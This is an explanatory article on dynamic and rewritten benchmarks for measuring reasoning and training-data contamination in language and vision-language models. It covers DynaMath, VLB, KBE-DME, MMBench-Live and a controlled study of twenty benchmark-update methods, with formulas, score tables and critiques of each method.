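Some of these changes leave the solution much the same, while others alter it considerably. Recolouring a curve shouldn't affect how a person solves the question, but replacing a linear function with a quadratic one may require different steps. A model can therefore fail on one variant but solve another because the second is easier.

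The number of possible variants also differs greatly between seed questions. About 17% have more than a million, about 30% have between 10 and 100, and about 7% have ten or fewer. When a question has few variants, a developer could generate them all and train on them.

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

For the main test, Zou and colleagues generated ten variants of each seed question, or 5,010 instances. Average-case accuracy is the share of all these instances that a model answers correctly. Worst-case accuracy is the share of seed questions for which it answers all ten variants correctly. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gets variant *j* of seed question *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. With N = 501 seed questions and M = 10 variants,

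average-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

reasoning robustness = worst-case accuracy / average-case accuracy

The minimum is 1 only if all ten answers are right, so a single mistake costs the model the whole seed question. These were some of the results in 2024:

| Model | Average case | Worst case | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 0.54 |
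| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 0.51 |
| InternVL2-76B | 54.0% | 24.6% | 0.46 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 16.6% | 1.8% | 0.11 |

Twenty students averaged 77.3%. They saw only two variants of each seed question, so their results can't be compared with the models' worst-case accuracy, which requires correct answers to all ten variants.

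The paper also reports that models did much worse on undergraduate questions, but those averages can't be right. It lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average-case accuracy on them as 33.3% and its worst-case accuracy as 33.5%, but worst-case accuracy can never be higher than the average.

#### What chance alone would do

Zou and colleagues take the gap between the two accuracies as evidence that the models don't reason reliably. But any model that makes occasional mistakes would show some gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each variant right, independently of the others. Its average-case accuracy is 90%, but it gets all ten variants right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Its robustness is 0.35/0.90 ≈ 0.39, lower than GPT-4o's, even though it has memorised nothing and no particular change to a question makes it more likely to fail.

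| Chance of getting each variant right | All ten right | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.39 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.63 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.91 |

The ratio alone is therefore not evidence for or against memorisation. For example, a model that had memorised all ten variants of 90% of the seed questions and failed every variant of the others would have a perfect robustness of 1.

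The ratio also tends to rise with average accuracy. Zou and colleagues found that larger models were more robust, but some of that difference may reflect their higher accuracy. Testing more variants would lower every model's worst-case accuracy, so scores are comparable only if they use the same number of variants.

Unlike the model in this example, real models are much more accurate on some seed questions than on others. GPT-4o got all ten variants right for 35% of the seed questions, but it would have done so for only about 1% if it had had the same 63.7% chance on every instance.

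### Chance errors and sensitivity to a change

The first step in separating chance errors from sensitivity to a change is to run each variant many times. If a model gets one variant right in 19 of 20 runs and another in 1 of 20, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. If it gets each of the ten variants right in about 18 of 20 runs, it will often miss at least one when each is run once, even though no variant is harder for it than the others.

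The second step is to link the difference to a particular change. For the V-shaped graph, a researcher could generate 50 images with the corner at zero and 50 with it elsewhere, varying colours and scales in the same way in both groups. Repeating a single image isn't enough, because a model may misread an incidental detail the same way every time.

Zou and colleagues did part of this by collecting five responses to each of 501 questions and measuring repetition consistency, the share of responses that gave the same answer as the first. It was 94.1% for GPT-4o, 92.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about 99% for Qwen2-VL-72B and InternVL2-76B. High consistency is unsurprising because they had set the models' temperature to zero, which minimises random variation in the output. These results don't explain why the models get one variant right and another wrong.

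DynaMath provides better evidence by counting the seed questions that a model could solve in some variants but failed every time in others. These made up 21.8% of the seed questions for GPT-4o, 18.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 29.9% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 28.3% for InternVL2-76B. Random errors can't account for many of these cases. In the V-shape example, GPT-4o was reliably right when the corner was at zero, but when the graph was shifted, it usually still placed the corner at zero. It may have been recalling the textbook case instead of reading the figure.

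However, such cases seem to be a small part of the problem. Zou and colleagues looked for questions to which Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept giving the same answer whatever the figure showed. When asked for the period of a sine wave, for example, it nearly always answered 2π. They attribute this pattern to memorisation and found it in 4.1% of the 171 questions they examined, or about seven.

In a separate analysis of Claude's mistakes, a third came from misreading the figure and 27% from faulty reasoning. Another 19% were calculation errors, which DynaMath says are probably due to random values that make the arithmetic awkward. GSM-Symbolic's larger numbers may have had a similar effect. People who write questions by hand tend to pick numbers that work out neatly, but a generator does so only if its conditions require it.

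### Scores in 2026

Developers now report much higher scores. In its February 2026 report on the Qwen3.5 models, Alibaba Cloud lists 86.8 for GPT-5.2, 86.3 for its own Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 85.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, 84.4 for Kimi K2.5 and 79.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. The model card on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* page lists 87.7 for that smaller model. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, ranks Qwen3.6 Plus first with 88.0 and marks all its DynaMath scores as reported by the developers. The text of Alibaba Cloud's April 2026 announcement, *Qwen3.6-Plus*, does not include that score or explain how the company scored DynaMath.

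None of these sources states whether the scores are for the average or the worst case. They are almost certainly averages, as a comparison of two reports suggests. *InternVL3.5* (2025) labels its DynaMath column "worst case" and gives its 38B model 41.7, while the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B an unlabelled score of 80.1. The two models have the same score on MathVista (81.9) and similar scores on MathVision, another visual mathematics benchmark (63.7 and 65.7), so it is unlikely that one is almost twice as good as the other at DynaMath alone. *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) states that it uses the average setting of VLMEvalKit, a common testing toolkit.

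If these scores are averages, the best models have passed the students' 77.3%. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning, partly because many of the seed questions were already public. Evaluators may also reuse the same variants, which effectively makes DynaMath a static benchmark. *H-OPD* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, describes DynaMath as a set of 5,010 questions, the same number that Zou and colleagues generated.

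The average also doesn't measure how consistent the models have become. A model with an average of 88% could have a worst-case accuracy anywhere from 0% to 88%. If its mistakes were independent and equally likely on every variant, its worst-case accuracy would be 28%.

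## VLB and KBE-DME: existing benchmarks rewritten by models

DyVal's algorithms and the handwritten templates of GSM-Symbolic and DynaMath don't suit questions about biology or law, where the answer is a fact rather than the result of a calculation. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced DyVal's rules with two language-model agents. The probing agent rewrites an existing question, and the judge agent checks whether the new version still tests the same thing. If it doesn't, the probing agent tries again. GPT-4-Turbo was used for both agents.

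The method makes five kinds of change:

- rewording the question;
- rewording the answer options;
- shuffling the options, which needs only ordinary code;
- adding background that is related to the topic but doesn't help;
- adding a fifth option that is plausible but wrong.

The researchers had models rewrite existing questions because they could not guarantee correct answers to completely new ones. Each rewritten question keeps the answer from the original benchmark, so that answer must still be correct after the rewriting. Thirty people checked 1,800 rewritten questions. They judged 94% equivalent to the originals and found the original answer still correct for 97%.

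This depends on a capable model. Both GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini Pro missed changes in meaning when used as the judge, and when used for the rewriting they introduced changes that even GPT-4-Turbo did not always catch.

GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 68.9% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and from 96.2% to 84.7% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. It fell less on GSM8K (95.2% to 88.5%) and hardly at all on three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (88.5% to 87.8%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the knowledge benchmarks. However, MMLU and ARC-Challenge were changed in all five ways, while the other two, which have no answer options, were only reworded and given extra background. Adding a fifth option, which makes a question harder for anyone, was among the three most effective changes. Shuffling the options, which shouldn't affect the difficulty,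 had less effect and even raised GPT-4-Turbo's score on ARC-Challenge.

As a control, experts wrote 30 new reasoning questions, which GPT-4 can't have memorised. GPT-4 scored 60% on both the originals and the rewritten versions. This is the right comparison, but 30 questions are too few. A drop as large as the one on GSM8K, the closest of the four benchmarks, would be two questions out of 30. Other researchers later tested Meta Probing Agents and similar methods under more controlled conditions.

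### VLB: editing the picture as well

In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues extend this approach to images. Their method, Vision-Language Bootstrapping (VLB), turns an instance with image I, question Q and answer A into

(V(I), L(Q), A)

where V is an edit to the image and L an edit to the question. The answer stays the same. There are three image edits and four text edits, and the researchers labelled each as making the question harder or easier. GPT-4o scored 77.6% on the original questions of SEEDBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, and these were its scores after each edit:

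| Edit | Intended effect | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Add an object to the image | harder | 70.9% |
| Remove an object | easier | 78.1% |
| Extend the image beyond its borders | harder | 73.7% |
| Replace words with synonyms | harder | 77.0% |
| Rephrase the question | harder | 75.9% |
| Add a relevant description | easier | 78.3% |
| Add an irrelevant paragraph | harder | 74.7% |

To add an object, GPT-4V takes the image, question and answer and lists ten objects that would fit without changing the answer, with a position for each. The image editor PowerPaint then paints one in. Because GPT-4V was poor at locating objects, removing one starts with a program called SAM, which outlines every object in the image. The system numbers the outlined objects, and GPT-4V only has to list the numbers of those that can be removed. To extend an image, PowerPaint generates more background around it, usually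 enlarging the image 1.5 times.

One of the paper's text-edit examples starts with the question "What type of flooring does the kitchen have?" The synonym edit changes "kitchen" to "cookroom". The relevant description mentions the window and the worktops, and the irrelevant paragraph is about a cookbook that brings people together over pies.

The vision-language model InternVL-2 then judges whether the old answer still holds. If it doesn't, the system makes another version. After five failures, the system puts the original back into the test, along with any contamination. This can't have happened often. Adding objects to MMBench's images caused the most rejections, an average of 0.44 per instance. Since each return to the original takes five rejections, fewer than 9% of those instances can have reverted, and the real share is probably much smaller.

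The judge helps. Without it, people found that the answer still held for only 81% to 84% of the images with an added object. In one failure, the question was about the size of a cat, and the added laptop covered most of it. With the judge, a panel of 20 people approved 96% of the image edits and 97% of the text edits in a sample of 2,100.

Some of the paper's own examples are still doubtful. To illustrate rephrasing for different users, Yang and colleagues turn "How does photosynthesis work?" into a question about how the light-dependent reactions differ from the light-independent ones, which has a different answer. They also intended the relevant description never to answer the question by itself. Yet one description ends by calling the scene an "indoor living space", just before the question asks what type of environment the picture shows, so a model can answer correctly from the text alone.

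### How much the benchmarks overlap with training data

Yang and colleagues measured overlap between three benchmarks (SEEDBench, MMBench and MME) and three public training sets, the largest with 100 million images. They counted two images as a match if their CLIPScore, a similarity measure, was above 0.9. For each match, they gave GPT-4 the caption of the training image and asked whether the answer to the benchmark question could be inferred from it. The highest overlap was 84.46% for images alone and 33.13% for image and text together.

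The second figure is more relevant because, as *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) points out, datasets often reuse an image with different questions. Matching text alone can also mislead, since a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" goes with thousands of unrelated images. But even the 33.13% doesn't mean that a third of the questions had leaked, because an ordinary training caption such as "a dog on a beach" answers a question about which animal is on the beach without being a copy of a test item.

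The researchers also compared the edited MMBench images with the originals. The average similarity was 0.95 after removing an object, 0.88 after extending the image and 0.82 after adding an object. By their threshold of 0.9, a typical image with an object removed still counts as a match for the original.

They then repeated the caption test with the rewritten questions. For SEEDBench images with a match in the largest training set, 65% of the original questions could be answered from a caption. This fell to 52% after the synonym edit and 40% after the irrelevant paragraph was added. Across all the benchmarks and training sets, between 19% and 71% of the questions with an irrelevant paragraph could still be answered from a caption. The researchers conclude that rewriting relieves contamination, but the drops are odd, because the captions didn't change and a question that keeps its meaning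 should be just as answerable from the same caption. GPT-4 may have judged inconsistently, or some questions may have changed their meaning.

### Why lower scores don't show memorisation

Yang and colleagues also combined the edits. The hard version adds an object and an irrelevant paragraph, while the easy version removes an object and adds a relevant description. These are some results on MM-Vet, a benchmark with free-form answers, for models from 2024 or earlier:

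| Model | Hard | Original | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.66 | 73.94 | 77.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.10 | 70.77 | 75.91 |
| InternVL-2 | 36.33 | 54.49 | 68.15 |
| XComposer2 | 30.55 | 38.48 | 60.55 |

GPT-4o's scores on the rewritten MM-Vet follow the difficulty of the questions. It lost 30 points on the hard version but gained three on the easy one, although both versions are equally new. Yang and colleagues suggest that falls after text edits fit with contamination, but if GPT-4o's original score had depended on remembering the published items, the easy version should have disrupted that memory too. The gain doesn't rule out memorisation, since a helpful description could make up for a loss.

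The drops in score also depend on the editing software. When a different program, BrushNet, added the objects, the model InternVL-2 lost 5.4 points on SEEDBench instead of 6.3, and TransCore-M lost 2.7 instead of 4.5.

Park and colleagues redrew MMStar's images so that a different option became correct. The new items were no harder, which avoided confusing difficulty with memorisation, and only the contaminated models did worse on them. The researchers repeated the test with NaturalBench, which contains pairs of real photographs for which the same question has different answers. A clean LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 66% on both halves, while versions trained on one half did up to 46 points worse on the other.

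These tests work because they change the answer, which VLB never does. A model that recognises the picture and remembers the answer will still be right. Another experiment by Park and colleagues shows that memorisation can still raise scores when questions are reworded. After they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on paraphrased MMStar questions with the original images, it scored up to 62% on the published wording, against 38% for the clean model. VLB's hard version can therefore lower the scores of clean models while leaving a contaminated one with much of its advantage.

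*SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to safety tests, which check how a model handles harmful requests. Models reword the prompts and edit or redraw the images, and a validator checks that the meaning is the same. Safety scores generally got worse, by nearly 10% for InternVL-3-78B. Leaked test items could be one reason, but some of the changes imitate ways of getting around a model's safeguards, so even a model that has never seen the original test is likely to score lower.

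### KBE-DME: extending the question

In *KBE-DME*, Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2025) object that edits such as VLB's often leave the core of a question unchanged. Their method changes which facts a model needs to answer the question. They apply it to OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, two benchmarks whose questions require outside knowledge as well as a photograph.

1. **Extract.** GPT-4o reads the image, question and answer, and writes down facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Some describe the image and others are background knowledge. Together they form a graph much like a scene graph. GPT-4o then marks the facts needed for the answer, and the system keeps the question only if at least one of them comes from the image.
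2. **Explore.** If the original answer isn't a noun, the program reselects facts by following the longest path in the graph from the image to a noun, which becomes the new answer. GPT-4o then suggests further facts about the current answer. Filters remove those that are unrepresentative, don't end in a noun or lead back to an earlier subject. The program picks one of the rest at random and adds it to the graph. It can do this up to three times, and each added fact is called a hop.
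3. **Express.** GPT-4o writes a new question whose answer is the object of the last fact.

One of the paper's examples starts with a photograph of birds and the question of what kind they are. It then develops as follows:

| Hops | Fact added | What the question asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | the kind of bird | woodpecker |
| 1 | woodpecker → taxonomic order → Piciformes | the birds' taxonomic order | Piciformes |
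| 2 | Piciformes → typical habitat → forests | the birds' typical habitat | forests |
| 3 | forests → primary vegetation → trees | the main vegetation in that habitat | trees |

The photograph stays the same, so a model that was trained on it and memorized the woodpecker still has an advantage, and the added hops then test general knowledge more than visual recognition. The question also becomes easier after the first hop. The second hop asks where the birds live, so answering it doesn't require knowing that they belong to the Piciformes. By the third, "trees" would be a reasonable guess for most birds, even without the photograph.

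Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of facts in the graph, as does the conference version of the paper, *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation via Knowledge-Enhanced Benchmark Evolution* (2026). The woodpecker example has the same weakness as some CLEVR questions, which could be answered in fewer steps than their long programs suggested. Testing models on the questions without the image would show how many can be answered from general knowledge alone.

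#### Results

On average, though, the questions did get harder. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | OK-VQA | 1 hop | 3 hops | A-OKVQA | 1 hop | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | 47.6 | 39.2 | 60.1 | 50.8 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.9 | 41.6 | 32.9 | 59.0 | 46.6 | 32.0 |
| Claude | 52.3 | 46.0 | 37.6 | 57.7 | 48.9 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 53.5 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 25.3 |
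| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.4 | 42.2 | 33.0 | 57.4 | 44.0 | 30.9 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large drop at the first hop may indicate contamination. The clearest case is LLaVA-OV-7B, a small open model that came first on both original benchmarks, then lost 17 points on one and 22 on the other. Its size can't fully explain these drops, because the equally small Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 5 and 13. But LLaVA-OV-7B could also have been trained on similar questions from the benchmarks' training sets, without having seen any test items. That would give it an advantage on the original type of question, which it would lose when the type changed.

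Another problem is that GPT-4o was one of the five models tested, and it also extracted the facts, suggested new ones, wrote the questions and graded the answers. On the original questions it came third on OK-VQA and second on A-OKVQA. On the generated questions it came first at every hop on both datasets. It may have learned more facts than the other models, but a test built from its own facts is also likely to favor it. A model that answered with a different but equally correct fact could be marked wrong, because GPT-4o decided which answers matched. Using one model to write the questions and another to grade the answers, and testing neither, would remove this doubt.

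Human reviewers checked a sample of 150 questions generated from OK-VQA. They rated 95.0% of the questions reasonable, 96.8% of the facts correct and 97.9% of the questions consistent with their facts. A three-hop question relies on about six facts. If the 96.8% applies to each fact separately and errors are independent, about 18% of three-hop questions include at least one wrong fact. A reasonable question may also have more than one good answer.

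### MMBench-Live: new images for an old specification

Unlike VLB and KBE-DME, which keep old photographs, MMBench-Live uses new images and questions but tests the same skills as the original MMBench. Liu and colleagues start with a written specification of the benchmark and its 20 tasks, such as reading text or comparing attributes. For each task, a vision-language model identifies what the images in a sample of the old instances have in common. For example, many of the questions about spatial relations use maps.

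The specification guides a search of Google Images, Flickr and selected websites. A judge checks the first ten results of each search. If fewer than seven suit the task, a language model revises the search terms, up to three times. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash then write multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and a plan for working it out from the image.

To check an answer, the system carries out the plan with specialised tools that detect objects, estimate depth or read text. A language model that can't see the image then works out its own answer from the tools' output, and the system keeps the question only if the two answers match. This catches many mistakes, but it also removes questions that are too hard for the tools, so the new test may have few questions that challenge the best models.

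An update costs about $30, while a similar dataset made by hand costs thousands of dollars and takes a month or more. The researchers manually checked a tenth of the images in each task, repeating the check three times, and found that 96.06% of the answers were correct. In one of the remaining errors, the tools found every toy car in a tilted grid, but the language model mistook a row for a diagonal. The 96.06% covers only the answers, not the plans, some of which use information the tested models don't have. One plan counts eight bottles and confirms the number from the image's title, which mentions an "8 Pack".

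#### Do the rankings stay the same?

Liu and colleagues ranked six open models on the old and new benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.83, the same as if three pairs of neighbouring models had swapped places, but six models give only a rough idea of how stable the ranking is. The correlation between scores on individual skills was only 0.43, so the new version is less reliable for finding out what a particular model is good at.

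They also built a version with Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL in place of the GPT models. Its correlation with the original MMBench was again 0.83, which they take as evidence that the method doesn't depend on GPT. But Qwen3-VL-8B rose from third place to first and was the only model whose score went up, from 80.4% to 82.5%. The other five lost between two and three points. As with GPT-4o in KBE-DME, a model did better on a test that its own family had helped to build. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they are a reason to build tests with models other than the ones being evaluated.

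#### Signs of memorisation

Liu and colleagues tested for memorisation with PaCoST, which compares a model's confidence on a question with its confidence on a paraphrase. A model that has memorised the question should be more confident with the original wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence was 0.012 higher on MMBench's original wording than on paraphrases, and 0.006 higher on MMBench-Live's. They present the smaller gap as weaker evidence of memorisation in the new benchmark, but warn that the method is mainly sensitive to text and can't prove a leak.

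Both differences are tiny, and the second should be zero if the method detects only memorisation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is older than the models that wrote the new questions, so it can't have trained on them. Yet the difference is statistically significant, so something else must also raise the model's confidence in the original wording. When PaCoST was applied to MMBench with VLB's three image edits, the difference rose to about 0.04. The edits probably affect the model's confidence in some other way, rather than making the benchmark more contaminated.

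Older models cannot have seen the new questions, but they may have seen the images. The searches accept anything uploaded in the past year, so a model trained during that year could have seen it. He and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their newly collected fact-checking claims. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose training cut-off is unknown, three similarity measures flagged between 35% and 56% of the claims as contaminated, possibly because its training data included web pages from the same months as the claims.

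## A controlled test of twenty ways to update a contaminated benchmark

Scores on rewritten benchmarks are hard to interpret, partly because outsiders rarely know which questions a model has already seen. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing language models that appeared to be clean and contaminating them on purpose. They then tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark, including Meta Probing Agents, by comparing each model before and after contamination.

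People update old benchmarks because good new questions are expensive. Sun and colleagues cite GPQA, whose 448 expert-written questions cost over $120,000, or about $270 each. But there was no clear way to tell whether an update had worked. The 2025 survey *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* notes the lack of standard criteria for judging dynamic benchmarks.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

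Some researchers counted an update as a success if a contaminated model scored lower on it than on the original benchmark. As with DARG and VLB, the score may drop only because the questions got harder. The drop may also be too small to remove the effect of contamination. For example, a model that would have scored 50% on the original before contamination might score 90% on it afterward and 70% on the update. It would still have much of its unfair advantage.

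Others compared the contaminated model's score on the update with the clean model's score on the original, and hoped for a match. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as in this invented example with five questions, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one:

| Model and benchmark | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
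| Contaminated model, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Clean model, update | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, update | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |

The contaminated model's accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, the same as the clean model's accuracy on the original benchmark, so the update passes both tests. But the update made questions 2 and 3 too hard for the clean model and question 4 easier, and the contaminated model gets question 5 right only because it trained on the original.

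Sun and colleagues therefore compare results question by question. Let R(M, D) be the row of ones and zeros for a clean model M on the original benchmark D. D′ is the updated benchmark, and M′ is the same model after training on D. The distance between two rows is the share of the *n* questions on which they differ:

H(x, y) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[xᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

The two measures are then

fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

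contamination resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M′, D′))

Fidelity is high if the update doesn't change a clean model's results. Resistance is high if training on the original benchmark doesn't change a model's results on the update. In the example, the clean model's two rows agree on questions 1 and 5, so fidelity is 2/5 = 0.4. The two rows for the update differ only on question 5, so resistance is 4/5 = 0.8.

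A good update needs both fidelity and resistance to contamination. Leaving a benchmark unchanged gives a fidelity of 1 but adds no resistance. Replacing math questions with history questions might give high resistance, but the benchmark would no longer test math.

### From clean to contaminated models

Sun and colleagues started with 14 open models and four benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful. They applied three detection methods:

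- whether the model finds even the least expected words in the questions unusually probable;
- whether it finds the benchmark more probable in its published order than in shuffled orders;
- whether it can reproduce a wrong answer option that the researchers have hidden.

The researchers dropped four models that failed at least one check, leaving ten with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They also added a fifth benchmark, RepliQA, whose questions are about fictional people and things. It came out in December 2024, too late for any of the models to have been trained on it.

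The screening may have missed some contamination. Qwen2.5-3B failed the hidden-option check on two benchmarks, but the 14B and 32B versions passed and stayed in the study, although the same developer presumably trained them on similar data. Park and colleagues found the shuffled-order check unreliable for vision-language models. It flagged Qwen2-VL-7B on MMStar (p = 0.006) before they contaminated the model, and it missed LLaVA-1.5-7B after they trained that model on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. If a model had already seen a benchmark, further training on it would change the results less, and the measured resistance would be too high.

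For mild contamination, which imitates a careless leak, Sun and colleagues mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary training examples and trained the model on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, which imitates cheating, they trained the model three times on the benchmark alone. The model saw each question three times in both cases.

The effect of contamination varied widely. With intensive contamination, Vicuna-7B gained 54.7 points on GSM8K, while Falcon3-10B gained only 3.3. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted unrelated text, to see whether the training had damaged them. This changed little in most cases, but Llama-3.1-8B got clearly worse after intensive training on RepliQA.

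### Updates that keep the meaning

Sixteen of the 20 methods try to keep the meaning of the question. Eleven of these make a single kind of edit, and the other five combine several. GPT-4o made the edits. For example, one question asks which statement best describes the Sun's effect on the oceans. The simplest edits put a meaningless web link in front of the question, misspell some words, or change "describes the effect" to "outlines the impact". Meta Probing Agents makes five changes at once, including adding an introduction about the Sun's importance.

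These are some of the average results on MMLU with mild contamination. The last two rows are methods that change the meaning.

| Update | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.927 | 0.883 |
| Shuffled options | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 |
| Inference-Time Decontamination | 0.836 | 0.899 |
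| Meta Probing Agents | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New question in the same style | 0.696 | 0.912 |
| New question about related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Contamination changed the results on 11.8% of the questions without an update and on 9.9% after Meta Probing Agents rewrote them. This reduction of about a sixth is statistically significant, but the rewriting itself changed the clean models' results on 31.4% of the questions.

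No meaning-preserving method had significantly higher resistance than no update on all five benchmarks. Some may still have helped, since a small improvement can easily miss statistical significance with only ten models. Two of the combined methods, Inference-Time Decontamination and Clean-Eval, had higher average resistance than no update on every benchmark at both levels of contamination. Inference-Time Decontamination adds background and rewords the question and options, while Clean-Eval rewords the question and translates it into Chinese and back. But the gains were often tiny. On GSM8K with mild contamination, Inference-Time Decontamination raised resistance from 0.748 to 0.768.

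Rewriting a question can also make its stored answer wrong. One TruthfulQA question is "At what age can you vote?", and the correct answer depends on the country. The Meta Probing Agents version adds some background about democracy in the United States and changes the question to the minimum voting age there. The correct answer is now 18, but the stored answer is still "It depends on which country you are in." A model that answers the new question correctly is therefore marked wrong, and repeating the memorised old answer is marked right. Such errors may be uncommon, since the method's creators found few of them in their human check.

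### Updates that change the meaning

The other four methods had GPT-4o write a new question inspired by the old one. Sun and colleagues tested them only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. One method keeps the style but changes the topic, such as from the Sun and the oceans to the Moon and the tides. Questions from the other three call for related facts, a practical application or an analysis.

All four updates had significantly higher resistance than no update. With mild contamination, their resistance ranged from 0.912 to 0.979. The highest figure was for questions about related facts on ARC-Challenge, where no update scored 0.923. Fidelity was only 0.655 to 0.766. For example, one original question asks what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce when they react. The analysis version is much harder because it asks how this reaction compares with other acid-base reactions. The answers also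 come from GPT-4o instead of the original benchmark, and a human expert disagreed with GPT-4o's answer to a question on the definition of moral wrongness.

On MMLU, replacing each question with one about a different topic preserved the original results slightly better than rewriting it with Meta Probing Agents did (a fidelity of 0.696 against 0.686). Some agreement is expected by chance. If a clean model gets 80% of the questions right on each of two unrelated tests, its results will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of randomly paired questions. A fidelity of about 0.7 may therefore mean little more than that the new test is about as hard as the old one.

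### Problems with the two measures

An update can have low fidelity even when the question stays the same. Shuffling the options on MMLU leaves the wording unchanged, yet it changed the clean models' results on 18.6% of the questions. On GSM8K, adding a meaningless web link changed the results on 11.5%. Much of the apparent loss of fidelity may come from the models' sensitivity to irrelevant details.

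Both measures can also be high for a useless update if the clean model answers few of the original questions correctly. Clean models could answer hardly any of RepliQA's questions. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, gained 92.9 points from intensive contamination, so its clean accuracy can't have been above 7.1%. If an update made every question impossible, this model would get them all wrong before and after contamination, giving a resistance of 1 and a fidelity of at least 0.929. Low clean accuracy could therefore explain why translating RepliQA into Chinese gave a near-ideal fidelity of 0.962 and resistance of 0.966 with mild contamination.

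Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, deal with this problem in their work on methods that change how a contaminated model generates its answers, instead of changing the test. On GSM8K, a clean Llama-2 model never solved nearly a quarter of the questions, so a method that simply made the contaminated model fail would look perfect on those. They estimate each model's probability of solving a question by sampling many answers. They then sort the questions into groups by the clean model's probability and give every group equal weight:

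gap = (1/B) Σ_b (1/n_b) Σ_q |p′(q) − p(q)|

Here B is the number of non-empty groups, n_b is the number of questions in group *b*, and the inner sum runs over those questions. The clean model's probability is p(q), and the contaminated model's probability with the method applied is p′(q). A large group of impossible questions can no longer dominate the result.

Using probabilities also avoids errors from random variation between attempts. If a model solves a question half the time, two single attempts will disagree half the time even when nothing has changed. This shouldn't affect Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice results, because they took the model's most probable option.

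Fidelity also penalises deliberate changes in difficulty. If an update lowers a clean model's accuracy by 30 points, its fidelity can't be higher than 0.7, even if every new question is valid. Methods such as DARG and VLB's hard version would therefore score low when they work as intended. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that low fidelity doesn't make an update bad and treat it as a reason to check the questions by hand.

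Questions that a program generates from scratch, as in CLEVR or DyVal, have no original to compare with, and the study leaves such benchmarks out. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) offers weaker evidence about them. Its researchers applied the hidden-option check to newly generated problems on machine learning and finance, and concluded that these are less prone to contamination than existing benchmarks. But models still guessed some of the hidden options in problems they had never seen, which the researchers suspect is due to patterns in the options. Neither study tests what happens when a model trains on other questions from the same generator.

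### Changing the image

Sun and colleagues tested only text. Park and colleagues ran a similar experiment with redrawn images, but to detect contamination rather than repair the benchmark. A program randomly picks one of the wrong options to be the new correct answer. GPT-4o then describes an image that would fit that answer, and an image generator draws it, following the outlines of the original image. People discard images for which the question no longer has one clear answer, which left 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions and fewer than 500 of MMStar's 1,500.

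If a model scores lower on the new images than on the originals, the method flags it as contaminated. The user doesn't need a clean copy of the model. These are some of the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on RealWorldQA:

| Training | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| Three passes over the test alone | 79.6% | 44.8% |
| Test mixed with 665,000 other examples, one pass | 51.8% | 50.0% |

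The second row is a clear case. The third is more like a real leak. The researchers count it as another successful detection, but the drop of 1.8 points is eight questions out of 440, which could easily be chance. The leak also hadn't raised the model's score on the original test, so there was little unfair advantage to detect.

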